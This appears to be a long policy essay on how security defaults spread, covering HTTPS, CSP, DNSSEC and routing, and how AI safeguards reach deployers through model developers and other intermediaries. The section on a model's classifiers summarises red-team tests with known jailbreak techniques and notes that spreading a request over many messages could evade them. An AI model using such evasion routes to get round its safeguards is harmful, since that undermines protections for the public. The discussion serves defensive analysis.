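Far more sites have a Content Security Policy (CSP) than ever used pinning. Helme found one on 1,365 popular sites in 2015 and on 170,057 in June 2026, about 21% of those that responded to his scan. Many of the policies do little against injected scripts. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues examined policies from a search-engine collection of about 100 billion pages and found that attackers could bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies. In a talk on the same research,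 *CSP is Dead, Long Live CSP*, Spagnuolo (2016) reported that 99.34% of hosts with a policy got no benefit against cross-site scripting.

Those figures are ten years old, but the main weakness persists. In Helme's 2026 scan, 46.8% of policies contain "unsafe-inline", an exception that generally allows scripts written directly into the page to run, including injected ones. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a chapter of an annual survey of the web, puts the share at 92%. Its figure is higher because it counts only policies that try to control scripts, while Helme's also covers the many that only upgrade insecure links or stop other sites from embedding the page. Neither figure exactly measures how many sites are unprotected, because browsers ignore the exception when a policy also contains certain stricter rules.

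Owners keep the exception because their sites would break without it. According to *Web Execution Bundles* (2025), earlier research found that 86% of sites could not adopt a strict policy because scripts on their pages insert code that the policy forbids. Much of that code comes from outside suppliers, so the site's owner can't simply rewrite it. Owners can test a policy in "report-only" mode, in which the browser reports violations but blocks nothing. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) cites a study of 10,000 highly ranked sites between 2012 and 2018 in which 56% never moved from report-only mode to enforcement.

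No browser maker could have fixed this with a common default, because a list of permitted scripts that suits a newspaper's site would break a bank's. A default was easier for cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser stores for a site and sends back with later requests. The SameSite attribute controls whether the browser also sends them when a different site triggers the request, and in early 2020 Chrome began applying a moderate setting to cookies that did not specify one. *Fetch Me If You Can* also cites a study of 5,000 popular sites in which adoption of the attribute slowed markedly once Chrome had finished this change. Only 18.94% of the sites had set it themselves by the end. The others got the moderate setting in Chrome without doing anything, so a count of deliberate adopters would have missed most of the protection.

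### Measures that need many parties to act

A site's owner can switch on HTTPS without waiting for anyone else to act. Measures that work only if several organisations act tend to stall for the same reason signed email did.

DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS records so that an attacker cannot send visitors to a false address. Someone has to sign the domain's records and pass a key to the registry for the domain's ending, such as .com, and the visitor's internet provider has to check the signatures. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), published by APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, reports that after 20 years, only 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures in 2025, and checking had reached 36%. Helme's scan found DNSSEC on 9% of popular sites. Setting up DNSSEC is manual and error-prone, much as setting up certificates was before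 Let's Encrypt. Several national registries, including those for Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, have automated the process. The registry for .com, which has 159.4 million domains, needs approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, before it can do the same.

Fear of breakage is also reasonable. On 5 May 2026, a programming error at DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domains, made about two thirds of its new signatures invalid. For roughly three hours, many people could not reach .de sites, including sites whose owners had never adopted DNSSEC, according to DENIC's *Final Report* (2026). Customers of providers that did not check signatures could still reach the sites normally, so they were better off that evening than customers of providers that had adopted the safeguard.

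IPv6 shows the coordination problem on its own, because it is not a security measure and its adoption doesn't depend on whether anyone cares about security. It replaces the internet's old address format, IPv4, which has too few addresses. A machine with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so for years an early adopter has to run both or pay for translation. Google first measured 50% of its users connecting over IPv6 in April 2026, three decades after the first specification. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the worldwide figure at 42%, after weighting countries by their number of internet users. Adoption was faster where it could save money immediately, as in new mobile networks such as Reliance Jio in India, which had no old equipment to protect and could build on IPv6 from the start.

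Routing security combines a low-risk safeguard with a riskier one. Internet networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic. Operators can publish a signed record of which network may announce their addresses, and other operators can drop announcements that contradict it. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that by February 2026, 60.3% of IPv4 routes matched a published record, but only 26.6% of measurement points were on networks that dropped routes contradicting one. Publishing a record carries little risk, but dropping routes can cut off legitimate traffic if someone else has made a clerical error, and about 2% of routes contradict their records.

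These figures also suggest that difficulty and risk hinder adoption more than a lack of early benefit does. A published record protects its owner only where other networks filter, so publication should have lagged if early benefit alone determined adoption. Networks published records anyway, apparently because doing so was easy and safe.

### Five tests

A safeguard has a good chance as a default if it passes most of the following tests.

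1. The deployer has to do little or nothing, on the first day or later. SCSV arrived with routine updates. By contrast, a domain's owner who adopts DMARC, a rule for handling email forged in the domain's name, has to come back and turn on enforcement. In June 2026, 51.4% of the popular sites with a DMARC record were still only monitoring.
2. It is unlikely to break the service, and someone can reverse a mistake quickly. Pinning failed on both counts.
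3. The first deployer to adopt it benefits even if nobody else follows. This was true of the login protocol SSH and, for most networks, untrue of IPv6.
4. One setting suits most deployers, as with SameSite cookies and unlike content security policies.
5. Outsiders can see who complies. A browser can tell that a page is unencrypted and warn the visitor, whereas APNIC has to infer from test connections which networks filter routes.

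The evidence is strongest for effort and breakage and weakest for visibility. Anyone who loads a page can read its pinning instructions or its security policy, yet both safeguards failed. Visibility matters mainly to an intermediary that wants to warn about a missing safeguard, refuse service without it or count how many deployers have it. The intermediary may also be able to see only that a safeguard is present, without knowing whether it is fully configured. Helme found HSTS on 252,846 sites, but only 21% of them used the settings required for the list of HTTPS-only sites built into browsers.

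Report URI's *10 Years of Web Security* (2026), which uses the same scan, contrasts measures that "improved by default" with others that stalled because nobody finished configuring them. Helme runs Report URI, which sells tools for that configuration work, but the DMARC and HSTS figures support the distinction.

A safeguard that fails a test today may pass it later. HTTPS would have failed the tests for effort and breakage in 2014, before Let's Encrypt automated the work without changing the protection HTTPS provides. Automation can help much less with a safeguard that has no single suitable setting.

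### AI safeguards against the five tests

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check the main model's inputs or outputs. Defences against prompt injection are meant to stop an AI agent from following instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or document. Tool permissions limit what the agent can do, and some require a person to approve an action first. Logging records requests, answers and actions. Provenance marks are labels or hidden signals that identify text, images or sound as AI-generated.

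The entries in the table apply when an intermediary supplies the safeguards ready-made. A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own servers would have to install most of them itself. The entries are judgements based on how each safeguard works, and a particular product may do better or worse.

| Safeguard | Effort for the deployer | Risk of breakage | Benefit to the first adopter | One setting for most? | Visible from outside? |
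|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | None | Model declines some harmless requests | Immediate | For plainly dangerous requests | Yes, through test questions |
| Input and output classifiers | None if the model's host runs them | False alarms, which the host can tune | Immediate | For narrow dangers | Partly, through test questions |
| Prompt-injection defences | Little to a lot, depending on the design | Agent may ignore legitimate instructions | Immediate | Difficult, since agents' tasks differ | Only through mock attacks |
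| Tool permissions with human approval | Someone has to answer each request | Unattended work stops | Immediate | For actions that nobody can undo | Hardly |
| Logging | Little | Very low | Mostly after an incident | Yes, apart from how long to keep records | Only to whoever hosts the logs |
| Provenance marks | None if the generating service adds them | Very low | Small until others look for the marks | Yes, for each kind of media | Yes, with a suitable detector |

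None of the six safeguards passes every test. Logging comes close, but customers and regulators can't see whether a deployer does it. Provenance marks have the same weakness as signed email. A missing mark proves nothing as long as many honest services don't add one.

How well human approval works depends heavily on which actions require it. If the furniture shop's chatbot asks a person before every action, the owner will receive dozens of requests a day to look up orders and will probably start approving them unread, as people learned to ignore browser warnings. If it asks only before paying a refund above a certain sum, the requests will be rare and each will deserve attention. The right sum differs between a sofa shop and a sweet shop, but requiring approval above some limit suits both, and a low starting limit does little damage before the owner changes it.

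"Immediate" in the table means only that the safeguard starts working without anyone else's help. A deployer may still see no reason to pay for one that mainly protects strangers, such as a classifier that detects biological weapons content. Being on by default matters more for these safeguards because few deployers would choose them.

### What a classifier costs and catches

Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, give some idea of how often a strict classifier intervenes. The classifiers watch for dangerous requests in cybersecurity and biology, and when one fires, a less capable model handles the request. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. It acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they sometimes caught harmless requests.

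That percentage is an upper limit on false alarms because it also includes requests the classifiers correctly stopped, as The Hacker News (2026) points out. For example, if 1% of sessions involved real misuse and the classifiers caught all of it, they would wrongly interrupt fewer than 4% of sessions. The percentage is also an average over very different users. A furniture shop might never notice the classifiers, because its customers rarely ask how to exploit a software flaw, while a security consultancy could trigger them every day.

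The Hacker News describes two tests of how well Fable 5's safeguards work. In the first, Anthropic set the model to block flagged requests outright and gave it cyberattack tasks. The classifiers kept it from making any progress, but the test did not include attempts to evade them. In the second, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques for getting around safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests. However, the partner sent each request as a single message, and a patient attacker can spread a request over a long conversation or invent a new technique. The results are good evidence that the safeguards stop casual misuse, but weaker evidence that they would stop a determined expert.

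Classifiers also take computing power, because they have to examine harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. They are smaller than the model they guard, which limits the expense. If the model's host includes that expense in its price, the deployer doesn't save money by switching the classifiers off.

### When a safeguard limits what the model can do

A serious objection to the comparison with encryption is that an AI safeguard may withhold what the customer is paying for, whereas a site that moves to HTTPS delivers the same pages as before to every visitor. Whether the safeguard should withhold an answer depends on who is asking, but a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask how a virus infects cells in exactly the same words.

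Anthropic's own decisions show that one setting did not suit everyone. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected many false alarms among biologists and accepted them because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. It also offered the same underlying model, under the name Claude Mythos 5 and with some safeguards lifted, to a small group that defends computer networks and infrastructure.

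The objection holds for refusals and classifiers in fields where the same knowledge can protect or harm. A default can still work in those fields if it covers a narrow set of dangers and lets verified specialists bypass it. Fable 5 gave the same service as Mythos 5 in more than 95% of sessions, so most users lost nothing. But if a default has many exceptions, someone must decide who qualifies, which takes more work than switching on a setting and may be beyond a small intermediary.

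Other safeguards do not reduce the model's abilities. Logging an answer does not make it worse, and marking an image does not stop anyone from generating it. A refund limit restricts what a shop's chatbot can do with the shop's money but not what it can explain to a customer. These safeguards are much more like encryption, and deployers who do not adopt them will find it harder to defend that choice as a considered trade-off.

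These safeguards can still have other drawbacks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a 30-day retention period for data from Fable 5, which lets Anthropic look for new attacks and for abuse spread over several requests, and helps it reduce false alarms. A furniture shop would probably accept this readily, but a law firm that has promised its clients to keep no copies of their documents might have to choose another model.

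## Finding the intermediaries that reach most deployers

A safeguard that does well on the five tests still needs someone to switch it on for thousands of organisations. The natural candidates are chokepoints, which are intermediaries that many deployers depend on and that can choose deployers' settings or refuse to accept them. A short calculation is a better guide to which chokepoint to approach first than size alone, because the largest may already protect most of its customers.

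### Estimating what one intermediary can add

An intermediary's gain is the share of all deployers that get a safeguard because of it:

gain = s × (1 − p) × k

Here s is the intermediary's reach, the share of deployers whose settings it can change. p is the fraction of those deployers that already have the safeguard, and k is the fraction of the rest that keep the default, neither opting out nor leaving for another supplier. Suppose a hosting company serves 10% of all websites, 40% of its sites already use encryption, and 95% of the rest would keep it once the company turned it on. The gain is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. The gains from several intermediaries can be added together if no deployer is counted under more than one.

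Planners can get s and p from a scan or a survey, but they can't observe k until the default is on, so they have to guess it. For an unobtrusive safeguard, a rough starting point is 83%, the share of Swiss businesses that were on the renewable tariff after it became the default.

### Web hosts in 2017

Web hosting is a good place to try the calculation, because outsiders can measure what share of websites each host serves and how many of those sites use encryption. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) scanned the million most popular websites on 31 August 2017, treating the first 10,000 as "top sites" and the rest as the long tail. HTTPS worked on 60% of the top sites and 45% of the long tail. The paper identified each site's host by looking up which organisation had registered the site's internet address.

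The table gives their figures for the ten largest hosts in the long tail. The last column is the gain if every remaining site switched and stayed switched, so k is 1.

| Host | Share of long-tail sites | Its sites with HTTPS | Possible gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 9.4% | 80.6% | 1.8 |
| Amazon | 5.8% | 60.0% | 2.3 |
| OVH | 3.4% | 49.2% | 1.7 |
| Google | 2.8% | 59.2% | 1.1 |
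| GoDaddy | 2.4% | 23.8% | 1.8 |
| Hetzner | 1.3% | 42.8% | 0.7 |
| Digital Ocean | 1.3% | 50.7% | 0.6 |
| Alisoft | 1.2% | 16.0% | 1.0 |
| Unified Layer | 1.1% | 32.0% | 0.7 |
| Linode | 1.1% | 48.5% | 0.6 |
| All ten (before rounding) | 29.8% | 58% | 12.5 |

Cloudflare had almost four times as many sites as GoDaddy, but most of them already had HTTPS, so converting the rest would have added about as many HTTPS sites as converting GoDaddy's remaining ones. Alisoft ranked eighth by size, but converting its remaining sites would have added nearly as many as converting Google's.

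Mirian and colleagues conclude that if the 20 largest long-tail hosts moved all their customers to HTTPS, adoption in the long tail would rise from 40% to 69%. Their own figures don't seem to support a gain of 29 points. The starting point should apparently be 45%, the figure they give everywhere else. The 20 hosts held 38% of long-tail sites, and the ten listed in the paper's table held 29.8%, which leaves 8.2% for the other ten. Moving the rest of the listed hosts' sites to HTTPS would add 12.5 points. Moving the other ten hosts' sites would add at most 8.2 points, if none of them already had HTTPS, for a total of 20.7. If those sites instead matched the long-tail average, the total would be about 17 points, enough to raise adoption from 45% to roughly 62%.

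The ten largest hosts, with 38% of the sites, could add 29 points only if no more than about a quarter of their sites already had HTTPS, but 58% did. The claim that five hosts could lift adoption among top sites from 60% to 75% has the same problem, since the published shares yield a gain of only 9.2 points. Mirian and colleagues don't show their calculations for either claim. They also left out the 13% of long-tail sites for which they could not find a host. If the shares in the table are percentages of the remaining 87%, the ten hosts' gain across the whole long tail shrinks further, to about 11 points.

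Seventeen points would still have been a lot to gain from 20 conversations. The remaining sites were spread over some 53,000 other address holders with about ten sites each, too many for anyone to approach one by one.

### Why a large share is not always reach

Shares like these measure how many customers an intermediary has, but its reach also depends on whether it can change their settings. To see what a small customer would experience, Mirian and colleagues opened accounts with eight of the hosts, mostly between December 2017 and January 2018. Cloudflare and OVH turned on HTTPS automatically for every new site, and Google did so on some of its services. GoDaddy charged extra for it on some plans and did not offer it on the cheapest version of its website builder. These policies fit the adoption rates fairly well, though the hosts' customers may also have differed in other ways.

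OVH is the exception, because fewer than half of its long-tail sites had HTTPS despite the automatic setting. One plausible reason is that the default applied only to new sites. If so, an estimate of what OVH could add by the same method should count only its new customers in s.

Makers of web server software had a larger share than any host. Apache and NGINX together ran more than half of the sites in the data, and both worked with Certbot, a program that obtains and installs a Let's Encrypt certificate with a single command. Yet knowing whether Certbot supported a site's software gave almost no help in predicting whether the site had HTTPS. The mutual information between the two, which is 0 when knowing one gives no help in guessing the other, was 0.002 for top sites and 0.003 for the long tail. An administrator still had to hear of Certbot and run it. Software makers can do better when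 a routine update includes a safeguard that is already switched on, as happened with SCSV.

### Counting money, requests or deployers

Nobody can scan a company from outside to see which AI models it uses. The available figures come from payment records, monitoring tools, surveys and the services that pass requests on to models. Some figures measure spending, others measure requests, usually in tokens (the fragments of text that models process and suppliers bill for), and only a few count deployers.

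Open-weight models show how much these measures can differ. In August 2026 they handled 56% of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that forwards developers' requests to many models, as Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. When Mozilla launched *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) in July, it estimated that these models accounted for about a third of AI use worldwide but only 4% of revenue. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, by the financial-services company Ramp, uses Ramp customers' payments to count American businesses that pay for a routing service, which gives access to many models, open and closed, through one connection.

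| What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway handled by open-weight models, August 2026 | 56% |
| AI use handled by open models, July 2026 | About a third |
| Revenue from AI that went to open models, July 2026 | 4% |
| AI-paying businesses on Ramp that used a routing service, August 2026 | 6.4% |

The rows cover different populations, so the gaps between them are not exact. But if open models' third of use and 4% of revenue cover the same market, open models would earn roughly a twelfth as much per unit of use as closed ones. Ramp assumes that fewer than 6.4% of businesses use open models, because routing services also sell closed ones. The true share could be higher, since a business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays no routing service and wouldn't appear in the data.

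Spending is the most misleading measure of how well a safeguard reaches the long tail of deployers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's lead economist, reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The typical firm in that top group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spends $16.32. A safeguard that covered only the top group would cover 80% of the revenue but miss 99% of businesses.

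Counting page loads instead of sites was similarly misleading about HTTPS. For a safeguard meant for small deployers, s should be a share of deployers. A share of requests is better when harm grows with volume, as with automated spam. Spending is mainly useful for guessing how much an intermediary fears losing a customer.

### How many deployers each AI layer reaches

The best figures on reach are for model developers. According to Kharazian, 44.8% of the businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so Anthropic and OpenAI together reached at most that share, and at least 28.6% of businesses (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) paid both. This overlap has grown quickly. Kharazian's earlier *Anthropic's breakout month* put it at 16%, up from 8% a year before.

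If both developers switched on the same safeguard, they would reach at least 79% of the businesses that pay for AI (44.8 out of 56.8) and possibly nearly all of them. One developer acting alone would achieve much less. At least 28.6 out of 44.8 of Anthropic's customers, or nearly two thirds, also pay OpenAI, and a safeguard from Anthropic alone would not affect their use of OpenAI's models. Businesses that pay Anthropic but not OpenAI make up at most 16.2% of the total, or 29% of those that pay for AI.

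These are shares of paying customers, and most of those customers may not be deployers in any meaningful sense. Ramp counts payments for subscriptions as well as tokens, so a firm whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails counts the same as one that built a product. Ramp's customers are also mostly American, according to the news site The Decoder in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*.

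Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* is a better source on organisations that build on models. Datadog sells tools for monitoring software, and it analysed records of model use from more than a thousand customers, up to March 2026. OpenAI's share was 63%, down from 75% a year earlier, although the number of organisations using it had more than doubled. Google's share had risen by 20 percentage points and Anthropic's by 23. More than 70% of organisations used three or more models. Datadog acknowledges that its customers take software performance seriously and favour cloud services, so they are not typical of the long tail.

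Datadog's records also show that deployers keep old models for a long time. In March 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined, although OpenAI had already retired it from ChatGPT. A safeguard that a developer trains into its newest model will not reach deployers that stay on the old one, but a check that the developer runs on every API request reaches deployers on either model on the same day.

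Cloud platforms probably reach a large share of deployers, but nobody outside them seems to know how large. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, the investment firm a16z reports that 78% of the technology chiefs it surveyed at large companies said they used OpenAI models in production, and 44% said they used Anthropic's. The OpenAI figure combines direct customers with companies that get its models through a cloud platform. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, expects Amazon and Microsoft to have a major part of the market for running open models, but he has not seen either company publish a breakdown.

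Without a breakdown, the gains from clouds and developers can't be added together, because clouds and developers serve many of the same deployers. If a developer could protect 40 of every 100 deployers and a cloud could protect 30, together they might protect as many as 70, or only 40 if all of the cloud's customers also use that developer's models.

Routing services process many tokens for a small share of businesses. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp pay for any routing service, though the share may be higher outside the United States. OpenRouter, one of the best known, processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, 111 trillion of them through six Chinese models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* shows that in early December a single model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek was processing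 77.8 trillion tokens a week, six times as many as the next model. OpenRouter and DeepSeek therefore look more like chokepoints when measured by tokens than by the number of businesses they reach through routing.

Frameworks reach fewer deployers than their fame among programmers suggests. Datadog detected a framework in almost 18% of organisations at the beginning of 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. It searched for 35 frameworks, so each one probably reaches far fewer organisations. Like Apache and NGINX, a framework runs on the deployer's own machines, and its makers depend on the deployer to install updates.

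Model hubs and app stores are even harder to place on this scale. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest hub for open-weight models, has analysed activity on its site, but downloads are a weak guide to deployment. A company may serve millions of people with a model it downloaded once, while an automated test that serves no one may download the same model every night. An app store reaches only deployers that distribute an app through it. The furniture shop's chatbot runs on a website, so its website platform's plug-in directory matters more to the shop than any phone app store.

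### How many AI agents rest on the same few models

Many small deployers choose a product whose maker has already chosen the model. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented the models and safeguards behind 30 such products as of the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose agents that can act through tools with little supervision, need no programming, and either attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. Thirteen of the 30 are business platforms, several of which let customers build their own agents.

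They report that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Elsewhere they write "the majority", which may be safer wording, since five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China, and Chinese developers run their own models. Either way, a safeguard that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google applied to every request would reach far more products than any one agent maker could.

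Products vary in how firmly they are tied to one developer. Nine of the 30 let users choose among model suppliers, so avoiding one supplier's safeguard may take one click. Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot, selects the model itself and supports only OpenAI's. A business that builds an agent on Breeze gets whatever safeguards OpenAI enforces and can't avoid them without leaving HubSpot.

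Twenty of the 30 agents support the protocol MCP, which gives it a broader potential reach than any model developer. But Staufer and colleagues note that the agents' makers often promote their own connectors over open MCP servers. An agent can therefore support MCP and still do most of its work through other channels, where an MCP default would have no effect. Only six agents, all business platforms, support A2A, a protocol for communication between agents.

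Twenty out of 30 products also doesn't mean two thirds of deployers, because the Index gives a niche product the same weight as ChatGPT, leaves out specialised agents such as coding-only tools, and favours large developers. The Index relied on public documents and did no testing, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. Its figures are good evidence of which layers the prominent products share, but they give no direct estimate of s.

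### Self-hosting and switching

An intermediary can reach fewer deployers when more of them run their own systems. On the web, Mirian and colleagues found HTTPS on only 25.4% of the self-hosted long-tail sites they could identify, compared with 45% of all long-tail sites. They classified self-hosters by hand from a list of the largest organisations, so the real share was probably larger than the 2.4% they counted.

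The equivalent in AI is to run an open-weight model oneself. The capability of open models is no longer much of an obstacle. In September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one widely used index, at 60% of the price, and Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months. But a business like the furniture shop still has nobody to run a model, so most small deployers will probably stay with suppliers. It is unclear how many larger deployers run their own models. Lambert calls all current measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

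Intermediaries can still reach some deployers who use open-weight models. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks run open models for paying customers and could filter every request. The open-model tokens in Vercel's and OpenRouter's statistics also all passed through an intermediary, since otherwise the two companies could not have counted them.

Customers can also leave for a laxer supplier. That is easier in AI than it was in web hosting, because most organisations in Datadog's data already use several models, and a customer of a routing service can switch without building a new connection. Market shares change quickly. On Ramp, Anthropic's share of businesses rose from 34.4% in April 2026 to 44.8% in October, and SpaceXAI gained 2.2 points in October alone. Ramp has also heard from businesses that set cheaper models as the company-wide default, so deployers do change a setting when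 it costs them enough. These changes seem to follow price and ability, and they don't show that deployers would switch to escape a safeguard. A safeguard would have to be annoying or expensive to matter as much.

Small deployers may be the most sensitive to price. Of the long-tail sites that changed certificate authority between 2015 and 2017, 29% moved to Let's Encrypt, which was free, compared with 7.7% of top sites. A supplier that charged separately for a safeguard might lose the customers the default was meant to protect.

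Customers who leave lower k in the formula. Suppose a developer reaches 40% of deployers, none of them already protected. If 5% of its customers opt out and another 15% leave, k is 0.80 and the gain is 32 percentage points instead of 40. The true result may be a little worse, because the formula ignores that customers who leave also lose the developer's other safeguards. If the developer's main rivals introduce the same default at the same time, customers will have fewer alternatives without it.

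### When each layer relies on another

An intermediary can also reach many deployers but not use that reach to improve security, because its staff believe someone else is handling the problem. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents usually come with protections built in, while platforms for building agents tend to leave protections to the customer. For example, Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit offer optional guardrail modules and publish little about what is built in. The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents. Business platforms also generally leave it to their customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

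Customers are badly placed to fill these gaps. Staufer and colleagues write that a platform like Breeze cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model. Model developers mostly test the model by itself, although an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its tools and permissions.

The mistake inflates p in the calculation. Suppose 100 shops use chatbots that one vendor built on one developer's model. The developer assumes that the vendor removes customers' addresses from the answers in 90 of them, so it expects to protect at most ten more shops and assigns its engineers to other work. The vendor, assuming that the model already removes the addresses, makes the same decision. In fact none of the 100 has the protection, and either company could have given it to all of them. Asking the other company about its safeguards would help, but its documentation may describe a module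 that no shop has switched on. To get a trustworthy value for p, a company has to test the finished chatbots, much as Mirian and colleagues got theirs by connecting to the sites.

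## Making the safeguard free and automatic

An intermediary that has found customers without a safeguard has to decide how much to ask of them. It can make the safeguard free, make it easy to install, or switch it on itself. These choices are separate. A free safeguard may take an afternoon to set up. An easy one may need only a single command, but somebody has to know the command and run it. An automatic one needs no action from the customer, though the supplier may charge for it.

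### What web hosts charged and what they left to customers

In 2017 and 2018, Mirian and colleagues opened accounts with web hosts and recorded how much HTTPS cost and how much work it took.

| Host | Price of HTTPS | What the customer had to do | Long-tail sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | None | Nothing | 80.6% |
| Google | None | Nothing on its simplest services; start the process in a settings panel on App Engine | 59.2% |
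| Digital Ocean | None with a Let's Encrypt certificate | Obtain and install the certificate | 50.7% |
| OVH | None | Nothing, for a new site | 49.2% |
| Hetzner | None | Request a certificate | 42.8% |
| GoDaddy | A dearer plan or a fee, such as $75 for a certificate | Pay, then use an installer on some plans | 23.8% |

GoDaddy, the only one of these hosts that generally charged for the safeguard, was 19 points below the next lowest. The benefit of automation is less clear. Cloudflare did far better than Hetzner, but OVH did no better than Digital Ocean, which left all the work to its customers. Digital Ocean's customers probably knew more about servers, since it rents out bare virtual machines, and OVH's default may have missed its older sites. Because the six hosts have such different customers, comparing them can't show how much automation adds beyond making the safeguard free.

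Other evidence suggests that small sites care about price. Let's Encrypt had issued 16.9% of the certificates in the long tail of less popular sites, but only 4.0% of those on the 10,000 most popular sites.

### Why an easy tool made little difference

Certbot, the one-command installer, is a good test of ease alone, and its support for a site's software was almost useless for predicting whether the site had HTTPS. Mirian and colleagues measured the link with mutual information:

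I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here X indicates whether Certbot supports a site's software, and Y indicates whether the site has HTTPS. The sum runs over the four combinations of X and Y. If X and Y are unrelated, p(x,y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the sum is zero. If half of all sites have HTTPS and Y can always be inferred from X, the sum is 1.

The mutual information for the long tail was 0.003. It would be about the same if half of all sites ran supported software and HTTPS worked on 48% of those sites and 42% of the others. A sample with equal numbers of Cloudflare and GoDaddy sites would give about 0.25 for the link between host and HTTPS. Certbot's support might therefore have been associated with a difference of several percentage points, but one much smaller than the difference between those hosts. Mutual information also has no sign, so it doesn't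 show which group did better.

The finding is about making an easy tool available, not about using it. Every site whose owner successfully ran Certbot got HTTPS, but customers of shared hosting often can't run commands on the host's server. The program was also less than two years old at the time. The finding suggests that publishing an easy tool does little for people who aren't looking for one.

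Making a tool automatic does not help if few people use it. Caddy, a web server program, obtains and renews certificates automatically, and Aas and colleagues found HTTPS on nearly every site that ran it. But fewer than 100 of the million sites in the 2017 scan used Caddy.

### How free certificates reached small sites

Most small sites got their free certificates through software their hosting company had already installed. By 2019, around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services. Many others used cPanel, a control panel customers use to manage their sites, and its makers had added a Let's Encrypt plug-in. This route was very different from Certbot's, as Let's Encrypt's logs for December 2018 and January 2019 show.

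| Program requesting certificates | Share of internet addresses that made requests | Share of domains covered |
|---|---|---|
| Certbot | 49.5% | 11.3% |
| cPanel plug-in | 3.0% | 48.7% |
| Squarespace's own software | Almost none (under 50 addresses) | 4.0% |

Certbot covered about ten domains for each address that used it, while the cPanel plug-in covered more than 700. Although half of the machines in the logs belonged to people who had installed Certbot themselves, about half of the domains got their certificates from a plug-in that the site's owner may never have noticed.

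A few companies hosted many of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. Unified Layer, whose network serves hosting brands such as Bluehost and HostGator, had nearly 34 million of these domains, or 27% of all that were publicly reachable. It is less clear how many domains got their certificates automatically. Aas and colleagues write that more than half of the reachable certificates were at hosts with built-in support, but that the largest hosts to turn it on for every customer held only 34% of the domains. The lower figure seems the safer estimate of the automatic share, because built-in support can still require the customer to turn it on.

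Automation also helps sites renew their certificates on time. Among less popular sites, Mirian and colleagues found that 60% of those that renewed in late 2017 did so only after the old certificate had expired. Only 2.9% of Let's Encrypt renewals were late. The samples differ, but the gap is large, and Let's Encrypt's managers are confident enough to make renewal more frequent. According to the *2025 Annual Report* (2025) of ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the service, standard certificates will last 64 days starting in February 2027 and 45 days starting in February 2028, down from 90. ISRG has also stopped emailing renewal reminders to owners.

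### Why the certificates had to be free as well as automatic

Unmitigated Risk's *How Let's Encrypt Changed Everything*, a blog post by a former technology chief of the certificate authority GlobalSign, argues that Let's Encrypt succeeded because of its open standard, ACME, and not its price. According to the post, resellers were already selling certificates for $3 to $5 by 2015, far below the large authorities' list prices. GlobalSign had also offered an automated interface since 2011, which Cloudflare used to give its customers free encryption. But each older authority had its own interface, so a host had to write special software for it and could not easily leave. With ACME, a host could change authorities by editing a setting.

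The author has a stake in GlobalSign's place in this history, but also advised Let's Encrypt. The point about interfaces is convincing, but the dismissal of price is less so. A few dollars is trivial to one site's owner, but a host with a million sites would have paid $3 million to $5 million a year at those prices, before any discount. Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018 serving all its users. Aas and colleagues add that payment gets in the way of automation, since a certificate can lapse because a credit card has expired. They also note that free certificates depend on automation, because an authority can't afford to give them away if an employee has to handle each one.

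### Who paid for Let's Encrypt

Most of the money for Let's Encrypt came from companies that benefited from it. Akamai, Cisco, Mozilla and EFF made the first commitments in late 2014. In 2018, corporate sponsors provided 83% of the funding, grants and major gifts 14%, and individuals 3%. Funding has since become more varied. Sponsorship made up 40% of income in the first ten months of 2025, although that income also covers other projects run by ISRG, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt. ISRG says Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has given €1 million to prepare the service for quantum computers.

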